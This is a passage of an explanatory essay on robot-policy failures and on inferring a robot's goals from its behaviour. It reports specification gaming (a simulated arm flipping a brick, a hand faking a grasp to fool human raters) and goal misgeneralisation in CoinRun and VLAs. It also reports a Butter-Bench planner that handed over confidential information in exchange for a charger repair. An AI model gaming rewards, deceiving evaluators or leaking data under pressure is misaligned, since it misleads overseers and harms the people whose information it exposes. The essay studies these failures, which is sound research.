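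A simple policy might turn a single random number z into a sideways position. In most current designs, a tiny change in z changes the output only slightly. If one value of z sends the gripper 20 cm to the left of a vase and another sends it 20 cm to the right, the values in between must produce every position in between, including the middle of the vase. Soh and Lim call this the topological barrier, and they prove a version of it for policies with many random inputs and many joints. Such a policy must have some chance of producing a forbidden movement if it sometimes goes left and sometimes right.

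That chance depends on how steeply the output changes with z. Suppose the forbidden strip is 20 cm wide, z follows a standard bell curve, and the output changes by at most 200 cm per unit of z. Then the z values that lead into the strip span at least 0.1 units. If the policy goes left and right equally often, at least 4% of its samples hit the vase. Making the output ten times steeper lowers this minimum to 0.4%, but developers generally want smooth policies, which are easier to train and move the robot more steadily.

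A policy can escape the barrier by dropping one of the routes. It can also choose left or right first, then generate a movement for that side only. Soh and Lim cite two recent systems that combine discrete choices with continuous movements and perform better, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

The result applies only if the acceptable movements form separate groups. An arm that can lift over the vase, for example, has a safe route between left and right. A wheeled robot facing a kitchen island can always stop, so the movement in between might be harmless hesitation that never gets it to the other side. The proof also shows only that the chance of an unacceptable movement is above zero. For a particular commercial model, that might be one movement in twenty or one in a billion.

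The precision barrier affects tasks that involve close contact, even if there is only one good way to do them. To push a plug into a socket, a robot must position it accurately in at least two directions at once. If the tolerance is halved in both directions, the target area shrinks to a quarter, and so does the success rate, unless the policy concentrates its samples more tightly. Flow matching does this over several passes. If each pass halves the spread of the samples, the five passes that π0.7 uses reduce it by a factor of 32. A tenfold tighter tolerance would need only three or four more passes, which helps to explain why these methods do well at delicate work.

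Near misses are common on real robots. Zhang and colleagues tested two other pretrained models, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, and found that their grippers got to roughly the right place about 80% of the time but then often missed the object, for instance by less than a centimetre when reaching for a sponge. The spread of random samples can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT learns to output a single movement rather than sampling one. The researchers also blame noisy depth sensing.

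The horizon barrier concerns whole tasks. At every step, the robot must choose a movement that keeps the goal achievable in the time remaining. If its chance of doing so is at most 99.9% per step, its chance of finishing the task is at most 61% after 500 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The calculation is similar to the one for compounding error, but it counts only errors that make the goal unachievable, so a dropped spoon doesn't count if the robot still has time to pick it up and finish.

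Checking plans before the robot moves reduces the risk, but each new proposal gives the checker another chance to accept a bad plan. Suppose a program proposes plans until a checker accepts one, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans. If the first 20 proposals are all bad, the checker has about an 18% chance of accepting one of them. Soh and Lim therefore recommend checking shorter stretches of a task and using the results to improve the next proposal.

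### Continuing a movement instead of looking

Soh and Lim's theory assumes that the policy has all the information it needs about the scene. In practice, a policy may receive good images but hardly use them.

One example comes from a student team's entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, posted on the forum LessWrong by a master's student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks of work with a research lead. The team trained its policy on 22 tasks and reported a final score of 1.78%, but Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 has no entry with that score. The post refers readers to a technical report for details and does not give the number of trials behind its percentages. It is one team's description of what it saw, and its numbers deserve less trust than its descriptions.

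During training, the team tracked validation loss, which measures how badly a policy predicts the movements in recordings it wasn't trained on. The loss became very low, but the robot "practically jittered in place", with an occasional violent jerk.

According to the team, the policy relied too heavily on the robot's joint positions. These showed which way the arm was already moving, and the policy had learned to predict more of the same. This works very well on recordings. If an operator starts or changes a movement at 5 of 500 steps, a policy that always continues the current motion is right at the other 495, or 99% of the time. But if the robot is standing still, such a policy will never start a movement.

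The jerks are harder to explain, and the post gives no cause for them. One possibility is that the robot twitched by chance and the policy continued the motion. An onlooker would probably suspect a loose cable or a failing motor, since nothing about the movement suggests behaviour learned from data.

Pim de Haan and colleagues had already described the general problem as causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that coincides with the demonstrator's action and misses what the demonstrator was responding to. To fix this, the student team hid the joint positions from the policy during part of its training, initially 60% of the time, so that it had to use the images. This kind of fix works only if the developers know which input to hide, and the team learned which one by watching the robot fail.

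The post compares the episode to an AI system that behaves well only while someone is testing it, although it adds that the policy was not reasoning about how to fool anyone. The comparison is loose, because the validation loss correctly measured how well the policy predicted recorded movements, but the team needed to know whether the policy could produce those movements from a standing start.

Larchenko and colleagues also found that some recordings in the same competition ended with the robot doing nothing, and that this made their policy more likely to stop before the task was complete. To a person in the room, the robot would seem to have given up or lost interest.

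### Acting without memory

A single camera image often does not show how far a task has progressed. In one BEHAVIOR task, the robot picks up a radio, turns it on and puts it back. The image of the robot holding the radio is nearly the same before and after the robot presses the switch. If the policy has no other information, the robot may put the radio down too early or start the task again.

The student team thinks this kind of forgetting explains its largest improvement. At first its robot used temporal ensembling, in which the policy makes new predictions very often and the robot follows an average of the recent ones. Halfway through a doorway, the robot would switch to opening the door and collide. It also carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down.

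The team then tried receding-horizon control, apparently on a whim. The policy predicted 50 actions, and the robot spent about two seconds carrying out all of them before the policy used a new image. According to the post, overall performance tripled and success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%.

According to the post, the robot did better because it had to commit to a plan. That is plausible, but the change also removed the averaging of successive predictions. If one predicted path goes through a doorway near the left side of the frame and the next turns back to the door, their average may be a bad movement, even if the robot could have followed either path safely. To separate the two explanations, the team could have kept the frequent predictions and followed only the latest one each time.

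A policy that commits to two seconds of movement will not react to a child who steps in front of the arm during that time. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in those two seconds. On most robots, π0.7 commits to half a second or less.

Larchenko's team kept its robot on track by giving the policy a running estimate of its progress. The team divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to recognise the current one. Single estimates were unreliable and sometimes placed the robot at stage 9 when it had barely started. The program moved forward a stage only if at least two of the last three estimates agreed, and moved back only if all three did. It also started each new prediction close to the end of the previous one, so that the robot would not switch abruptly from one route to another.

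The post goes too far in attributing the forgetting to current VLAs in general. GEN-1.5's 30-second memory window would cover a doorway or a radio switch. But in a task that lasts more than six minutes, a robot with that window could still forget why it went to the garage.

### Recoveries in the same robots

The student team's robot also did useful things that nobody had taught it. After a missed grasp, it would back up, turn and try again. After hitting a door frame, it would approach from a different angle. According to the post, no training demonstration contained these retries. The post doesn't describe a search of the recordings, but the claim is credible for missed grasps because the rollbacks during data collection kept failed steps out. Backing up and turning are ordinary driving movements, but the recordings probably didn't show the robot using them after a failure.

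Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, a summary by the winning team, similarly reports that models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, while the model trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up an item it had dropped. Other tasks in the set include picking things up from the floor, so the model could reuse that movement. But it rarely learned to reopen an empty gripper, so the team needed its hand-written rule.

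The robot's behaviour in the doorway is better evidence for broad training than the validation losses the student also cites. The model trained on many tasks often had a lower validation loss than models trained on one, but this is weak evidence because the same post shows that a robot can jitter in place while its validation loss looks excellent.

The post also argues that if helpful behaviour can appear without anyone predicting it, harmful behaviour can too. This follows because the training objective has no term for whether a movement worked. A backward movement that frees a robot from a door frame could also knock over someone standing behind it. The team's observations do not show how often harmful surprises occur compared with helpful ones.

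### Which failures are most common?

Zhang and colleagues replayed logs and videos of failed trials, mostly to find the earliest error that led to each failure. They sorted 180 failures from real and simulated robots. About three-quarters of them were errors in carrying out the task:

| Type of failure | What an onlooker might see | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | The gripper closes beside the object or pushes it away | 32% |
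| Releasing or placing | The gripper opens too early, and a sponge lands on the rim of the pot | 18% |
| Drifting off course | A fold or a pull on a zip goes further and further askew | 15% |
| Following the instruction | The robot does a different job, or uses the wrong object | 10% |

The researchers attributed the remaining quarter to weaknesses in the model, such as misjudging where an object is or misunderstanding a phrase. These categories overlap with those in the table, since a robot that misjudges an object's position will also miss its grasp.

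The exact shares are uncertain. OpenVLA-OFT alone failed in about 174 of 200 trials in the easiest setting, so 180 cases are a small part of all the failures, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen. Some of its success rates are also odd. For example, 87% of 50 trials would be 43.5 successes. Still, Larchenko and colleagues reached a similar result with a different robot in simulation. Clumsiness in picking up and releasing objects caused around a third of the failures they labelled, though they describe their labels as subjective.

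Failures to follow the instruction may be the easiest to misread, because the robot may look competent and purposeful while doing the wrong job. In one trial, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot began to clean a dish instead. Its training data included many recordings of cleaning dishes with a sponge, and Zhang and colleagues think this pattern overrode the instruction. In rare cases, Larchenko's robot drove to the location of a different task.

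Larchenko's team labelled some weird behaviour "confusion", which probably began when the robot entered an unfamiliar state. The robot sometimes started to fall backwards as it squatted to pick something up, or kept trying to drive while an obstacle blocked its base. When it was looking for an object, the randomness in its predictions helped it explore, but the robot could also cross the same area repeatedly.

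Some movements serve no visible purpose. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) reports that a VLA moved its arms unnecessarily while driving between places in the BEHAVIOR tasks. Alternating the VLA with a conventional motion planner, a program that calculates a route, raised the average partial-credit score by 113%. Scores improved on 31 of the 50 tasks and fell on 3. Such a large gain without new training data suggests that the VLA already had many of the skills it needed but often failed before it could use them.

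The 2025 results are already out of date. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), by the previous year's winners, reports that their score on the original 50 tasks rose from 26.0% to 37.1%, even though the robot had less time for each task. The team also had the AI model Astra operate the robot using tools for observing and moving. On 14 tasks chosen because the learned policy struggled with them, Astra scored 63.9% and the policy 10.8%. The gap would be smaller on a random selection of tasks. The figures come from the team's own evaluation, in which the learned policy scored at least 75% on 13 of the 100 tasks and zero on 8.

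## When does a robot pursue something other than the task it was given?

*RoboThink* (2026), a paper about pairing robot policies with a supervising AI model, distinguishes wrong execution from wrong goals. A robot asked for the blue cup makes the first error if it knocks the cup over while reaching for it, and the second if it carefully brings the red cup instead. A wrong goal can be hard to correct once the robot has started, because a policy can follow a new instruction only from familiar states, and states partway through the wrong task are usually unfamiliar.

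Calling the red cup the robot's goal means that "bring the red cup" predicts what the robot will do when circumstances change. For example, if someone moves the red cup away, the robot will reach further. Calling the cup a goal doesn't imply that the robot has wishes.

A robot can learn a wrong goal because its reward measures the wrong thing. It can also learn one when the reward is correct, if the training situations never distinguish the intended goal from another.

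### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from AI research (*Specification gaming*, 2020). Two of the best known, both from 2017, involve simulated robots.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks, so they added smaller rewards for the steps before stacking. In their published scheme, the arm earns 0.125 when its fingers reach the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The 3 cm rule is meant to detect a grasp, on the assumption that the brick can only be that high if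 the arm is holding it.

In an early version of the rewards for training a robot arm to stack a brick, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which was on the underside according to Krakovna and colleagues. If the arm turned the brick over, the underside ended up on top, and the arm collected the grasping reward without lifting anything. In another failed version, the arm would not stack the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

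The arm could do the real task. With better rewards and some help during training, it stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick only in passing and don't report how often it happened.

The other case came from an attempt to avoid hand-written rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A network then learned a reward that predicted their choices, using the formula

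P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to raise its predicted reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained on human preferences to grasp objects. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

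If people cannot tell a real grasp from a false one, they will choose each about equally often, and the network will learn to give both the same reward. The false grasp is easier, so the policy is likely to learn it first. People approved of hand positions that looked like grasps, and training made those positions more common. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, although the policy didn't need any information about them.

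Whether the flipped brick counts as a failure depends on what the researchers wanted to know. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is a good sign if they were testing whether an algorithm can find new ways to earn a reward. They also warn that better algorithms may find loopholes that weaker ones miss. A policy that learns only from demonstrations has no reward to exploit, but many developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. Well-documented cases of reward exploitation are much harder to find on physical robots than in simulation, and recent experiments on VLAs mostly concern goals the training data left ambiguous.

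### What CoinRun's agent learned

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The standard demonstration involves a video game character, not a robot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

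The character started each level on the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. The reward was correct, but in training an agent could earn it equally well by going to the coin, moving right, or heading for the wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

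This test is harder to interpret than it looks, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the paper's baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests it was moving right. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes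 for the coin.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

Checking whether the robot earned its reward helps to distinguish this problem from specification gaming. The arm earned its reward by flipping the brick, so the reward needed correcting. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin. Changing the reward would not have helped, because it already matched what the researchers wanted.

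### Robots that fetch the usual object

Robot demonstrations can contain the same kind of ambiguity. If every recording of a particular table shows someone picking up a soup tin, a policy can match the recordings either by following the instruction or by picking up the tin whenever that table appears.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this on physical robots in six scenes. They left each scene unchanged but replaced the original object in the instruction with another that the robot could see and reach. π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%. GR00T N1.7, another VLA, went for the requested object in 4.2% and the original one in 94.2%. π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 90.8%.

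The policies did use language to some extent. When the researchers replaced the instructions for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, with random sentences, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on one set of tasks. It fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on another set, in which all ten tasks share the same scene. The policy seems to have relied on the words much more when it could not infer the task from the scene alone. Jiang and colleagues could also work out the requested object from the network's internal values, even though the request rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

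Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested how π0.5 chose which object to reach for. When they moved the target object by 10 cm in simulation, the robot adjusted its reach. When they swapped the positions of two objects, it often went for whatever was now in the target's usual place. They then combined the two changes in nine tests, and in all nine the robot went to the wrong object at its new position. It used its camera to reach the object accurately, but it chose the object based on where the target usually was.

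Across 381 tests of this general kind, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of runs, at least roughly met the changed requirement in 27%, and moved with no clear pattern in the other 4%. The researchers designed the tests to expose this weakness, so the percentages don't measure how often π0.5 fails in everyday use. They also depend on human labels, although a second person who labelled 117 of the runs largely agreed with them.

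The remedy resembles the one for CoinRun. Chen and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and processed the matching demonstrations together. With the same number of demonstrations, this raised a real UR5e arm's success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

Variety in the training data helps only if the policy can detect what has changed. In an early version, the team mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy had two movements for the same instruction and little visual information to indicate which to use.

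The swapped-object failures can reasonably be called goal misgeneralisation, since the robot moves competently towards a target that was right only in training. Other failures look more like habits. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot told to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the dressing, the gripper still reached for the place where it usually was and closed on nothing. The robot also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". If its goal had been to get the dressing, it should at least have reacted when the dressing was missing.

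*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a related test in which researchers showed the robot a single object and asked for a different one. The VLAs almost always grasped the visible object anyway. If an owner happened to ask for the object in view, the same behaviour would look like obedience.

### What a planner brings from its text

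Some robots use a language model to decide what to do next and a VLA to carry out the movements. The language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including fiction about robots, and some of that text can affect its choices.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners for a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs. The researchers chose a robot without arms so that it would not need a VLA. The model used camera images and a map to choose an action, such as driving to a point, taking a photo, sending a message or waiting. The six tasks included finding a delivery, working out which package held butter, and taking the butter to someone.

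Each model attempted each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while three people who controlled the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 37%, a difference of only one success in 30 attempts. The models are from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

Gemini's response to the request "pass the butter" is the clearest case of text affecting behaviour. Instead of doing the task, it replied with lines from a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot asks about its purpose and despairs when it learns that it exists to pass butter. The request matched a well-known joke, and the model continued it. An owner might think the robot was refusing.

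During early development, outside the scored tests, the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned, while the program kept prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock. After repeated failures, the model produced pages of exaggerated text, including an announcement that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", a mock therapy session and a parody of a song from *Cats*.

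The distressed-sounding messages closely resemble familiar writing, such as film dialogue about malfunctioning robots and jokes about software errors. A language model can produce this style without having a goal of staying charged. The robot had already been told to dock, so its attempts to reach the charger don't show such a goal either. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis with each failed attempt.

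The incident led the team to test whether a low battery could make a model misbehave. They made the planner believe its charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though the researchers say it may not have understood the document was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but told them where to find the laptop. Making the same request with a full battery would help show whether the threat had any effect.

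The planners also made mistakes that didn't come from a wrong goal. Some tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Another model had a sensible plan to warn people about the stairs by photographing them, but the robot went over the edge as it drove closer.

### Goal, habit or accident?

The household robot pushed in the chairs because it was copying its operators' habit. An engineer who didn't know this might think the robot's goal was a tidy room, or that its arm caught the chairs on its way back. To find out which explanation is right, she could change the scene so that each one predicts something different.

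| Change | Goal: chairs under the table | Habit: push after loading dishes | Accident: the arm catches the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair stands across the room | The robot fetches it | It pushes where the chair usually stands | It leaves the chair alone |
| The chairs are already in | It does nothing | It still makes the pushing movement | It may brush past them |
| A chair slides back out | It pushes again | It moves on | It moves on |
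| The arm returns by another route | It still pushes the chairs in | It still pushes | The chairs stay where they are |

These predictions are only tendencies. A robot that leaves the distant chair alone may have the goal but be unable to fetch the chair, so the engineer should first check that it can do so when told to. She should also repeat the tests. Suppose a second push after the chair slides out has an 80% chance under the goal explanation and a 10% chance under the habit explanation. Seeing that push in one trial favours the goal explanation by a factor of 8. Seeing it in all of three independent trials favours it by a factor of 8³, or 512.

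Langosco and colleagues use a more general version of this comparison in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They calculate how likely a recorded path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Here R is a possible goal, η(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the path τ if the agent were pursuing R. p_device(τ) is the corresponding probability for policies that follow fixed rules without optimising anything. The agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

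In a test on a small grid, one policy kept going to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random anywhere else, and the calculation gave a probability of about 7% that it was goal-directed. The method is hard to use on a real robot because someone would have to list the possible goals and say how plausible each one is, and the calculation soon becomes too large.

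A robot's behaviour may also be part goal and part habit. In the swapped-object tests, π0.5 chose its target by habit and then pursued it flexibly. GEN-1.5's unrequested block sorting could be similar. A test using blocks of the same colour but different categories would at least show which rule the robot was following. Such tests can only compare explanations someone has thought of, and behaviour alone cannot rule out every other goal.

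An owner who told her robot to touch nothing else can fairly complain if it touches something else, whatever the reason. Generalist, which counts what a robot should not do as part of success, calls GEN-1's improvised actions a strength but "at times a liability". Its examples are shaking a bag to settle an object inside, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for falling objects.

This is a useful admission from a company that advertises improvisation as one of its model's main strengths. Shaking a bag to settle its contents works for potatoes but will break eggs, and a robot that reaches for a falling knife may reach towards the person who dropped it. Generalist says it aims to steer its models more precisely towards what users want, but the announcement describes no test of whether GEN-1 avoids improvising when it should.

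## Why is it hard to infer a robot's purpose from what it does?

An engineer who wonders why a robot pushed in the kitchen chairs can move them and run the robot again to test different explanations. A visitor who sees only one run and can't rearrange anything will probably still form an opinion about what the robot is trying to do, using abilities she developed for understanding people.

### How people infer goals from movement

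People see goals in very simple movements. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of geometric shapes. Viewers told long stories about the shapes and described their characters, as van der Woerdt and Haselager recount in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019). Admoni and Scassellati write in *A Multi-Category Theory of Intention* (2012) that such impressions seem "immediate and irresistible", but they depend on how the shapes move. In a later experiment, people readily saw a "wolf" shape chasing a "sheep" shape, but the impression vanished when the wolf's path strayed too far from the sheep's direction.

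The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) explain them in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, using his example of a chess computer. From the physical stance, a person would predict the computer's moves from the state of its parts and the laws of nature, which is hopeless because it has so many parts. From the design stance, she would follow its program, but Dennett thought the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to do this. She can instead take the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and goals. She treats the computer as a rational player and works out its best move. She doesn't have to believe that it really wants to win, just as people can follow Donald Duck's plans without thinking he exists.

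Dennett's chess player knows her opponent's goal in advance. A person watching a household robot often has to work it out from the robot's movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it, while an observer starts with the actions and infers the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule in its simplest form:

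P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, which is how probable the goal seemed before the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, which is the chance that an agent with that goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To estimate the likelihoods, the observer assumes that agents choose roughly efficient ways to reach their goals. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe this as a long-standing principle in the study of how people understand one another. Baker and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that even infants under a year old use a version of it. Infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could infer the third.

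Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing adults animated figures that moved through simple mazes. The researchers' model assigns a cost of 1 to each step north, south, east or west and √2 to each diagonal step. Standing still also has a cost of 1 until the figure reaches its goal, after which there are no further costs.

The model allows for mistakes, since nobody always takes the lowest-cost option. In a common version, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost one. Suppose a figure can reach a cup by a route with a cost of 5 or one with a cost of 7. If β is 1, it takes the lower-cost route about 88% of the time. If β is 0.5, this falls to 73%, and if β is 0, the figure chooses at random. An observer who sees it take the higher-cost route therefore has some reason to doubt that it was heading for the cup,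 but how much depends on the β she assumes.

The models predicted people's judgements well, though only for cartoon figures in mazes with a few possible goals. A kitchen offers far more.

### A robot lifts the paper off a bowl

Suppose a robot lifts a sheet of paper off a bowl and then puts it back. An observer considers three explanations: the robot is going to fill the bowl, it is tidying the table, or it is malfunctioning.

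| | Fill the bowl | Tidy the table | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of lifting the paper | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the lift | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Chance of then putting it back | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability after both actions | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.004 |

For the lift, the products are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.002. Dividing each by their total, 0.302, gives the probabilities in the third row. When the robot puts the paper back, the observer repeats the calculation with these probabilities as the priors.

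Tidying is now the most probable explanation at 62%, although lifting a sheet of paper and putting it back is a strange way to tidy a table. It ranks first because the other explanations fit even worse. Across all three, the chance of putting the paper back was only about 3%, but the observer loses this information by scaling the results to add up to 1. The rule always divides the whole probability among the listed explanations, however badly they all fit.

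The observer's list of explanations may not include the true one. For example, the robot might be repeating a recorded routine in which someone lifts the paper, looks underneath and puts it back. Suppose the observer had given this explanation a prior of 5%, reduced the others in proportion, and assumed that under it the robot had a 30% chance of lifting the paper and an 80% chance of putting it back. This explanation would have ended up the most likely at 57%, and tidying would have fallen to 27%. An observer who looked away briefly could also have missed the action that explained the others, because GEN-1.5's robots put a block in the bowl before they put the paper back.

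A low total can be a sign that something is missing, but any action is improbable if the observer describes it in enough detail, such as by including the exact angle at which the paper lands. The 3% is suspicious only if other actions described in the same detail, such as reaching for something to put in the bowl, were much more likely.

The result also depends on the priors, so two people can watch the same robot, reason without error and still disagree about its goal. An observer who began with 80% for filling the bowl and 10% for each of the other goals would end at about 70% for filling, still the most likely goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that goal inference needs strong prior knowledge of which goals agents are likely to have.

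Malfunction was a weak explanation in the example because it is compatible with almost anything. A broken robot might just as well have thrown the paper or frozen, so any particular action is unlikely under that explanation. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, illustrate this with a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both explanations fit, but powers of two is the better guess because it allows far fewer numbers.

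One set of experiments tested how people interpret movements with no obvious use. In one experiment, 128 American adults watched a cartoon character called Tim jump, slide to one side, return and repeat the sequence on the other side. Some saw Tim in an empty space, while others saw the same movements with coloured balls and boxes added, so that he seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. Across three experiments, people concluded that the movements themselves were the goal only if they looked intentional and were not an efficient way to achieve anything else.

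A person could make the same inference about the robot in the BEHAVIOR tasks that moved its arms unnecessarily while driving. If the movements look smooth and deliberate but achieve nothing, she may decide the robot is dancing or signalling. Those explanations would be more satisfying than a malfunction, but further from the truth.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Observing a robot for longer can rule out some purposes, but some ambiguity remains even if the observer sees everything it does. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to infer the reward an agent is maximising from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of rewards can fit an agent's behaviour, even assuming that the agent behaves optimally.

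The most extreme example of a reward that fits the observed behaviour is zero for everything. It makes no action better than any other, so whatever the robot does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward but doesn't prove that the chosen reward is the right one.

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, even in ordinary tasks. A robot that puts every dish in the dishwasher might be rewarded for clean dishes, an empty table or dishes out of sight. In a kitchen with a working dishwasher and nowhere else to put things, the robot would do the same thing under all three rewards. Its behaviour would depend on the reward once the dishwasher was full. A robot rewarded for an empty table might then stack the plates on the floor.

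Observing an agent in different situations can help identify the reward it is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for agents whose choices are noisy in a known way, observations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. So can observations of the same agent when it gives future rewards two different weights. Both methods require knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions. They also assume access to its full policy, but as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, people more often have only a limited number of recorded runs.

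### Not knowing how the agent falls short

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that knowledge. The paper is about computers that try to learn what people want, but its basic argument applies to any agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two hidden parts. One is a reward R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the observer's task easier, they assume she knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

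Even so, she can't recover R. For any reward at all, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy, since a planner could simply ignore the reward and always output that policy. The household robot's behaviour is compatible with all of these pairs:

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward | What pushing in the chairs would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions that raise the reward, with some lapses | High for a tidy room | The robot wants a tidy room |
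| Chooses actions that lower the reward, with the same lapses | High for an untidy room | The robot wants an untidy room and works against itself |
| Makes fixed responses, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The robot wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | The robot wants to make exactly these movements |

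The second row works because the two reversals cancel out. The same happens in the formula for noisy choices, where changing the sign of both β and the costs leaves e^(−β × cost) unchanged. An agent that usually takes low-cost routes therefore looks identical to one that assigns those routes high costs and prefers high-cost routes.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second row, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces the sensible pair in the first row only has to reverse two signs to produce the second. To produce the third, it needs a few extra instructions that run the planner, obtain the policy and output it as a fixed set of responses with a reward of zero.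 The second and third rows can therefore never be much more complex than the first, and the third may be simpler.

A strict preference for short programs might still favour the first row over the second if those signs made the program longer. But this depends on the programming language. If "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest", the difference in length can disappear.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for languages that can express the necessary operations briefly. They also conjecture that a sensible account of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account must specify many biases in detail, and that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. Nobody has found a simple recipe for inferring preferences from behaviour.

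A wrong guess about the reward is dangerous in practice because someone may act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the observations makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

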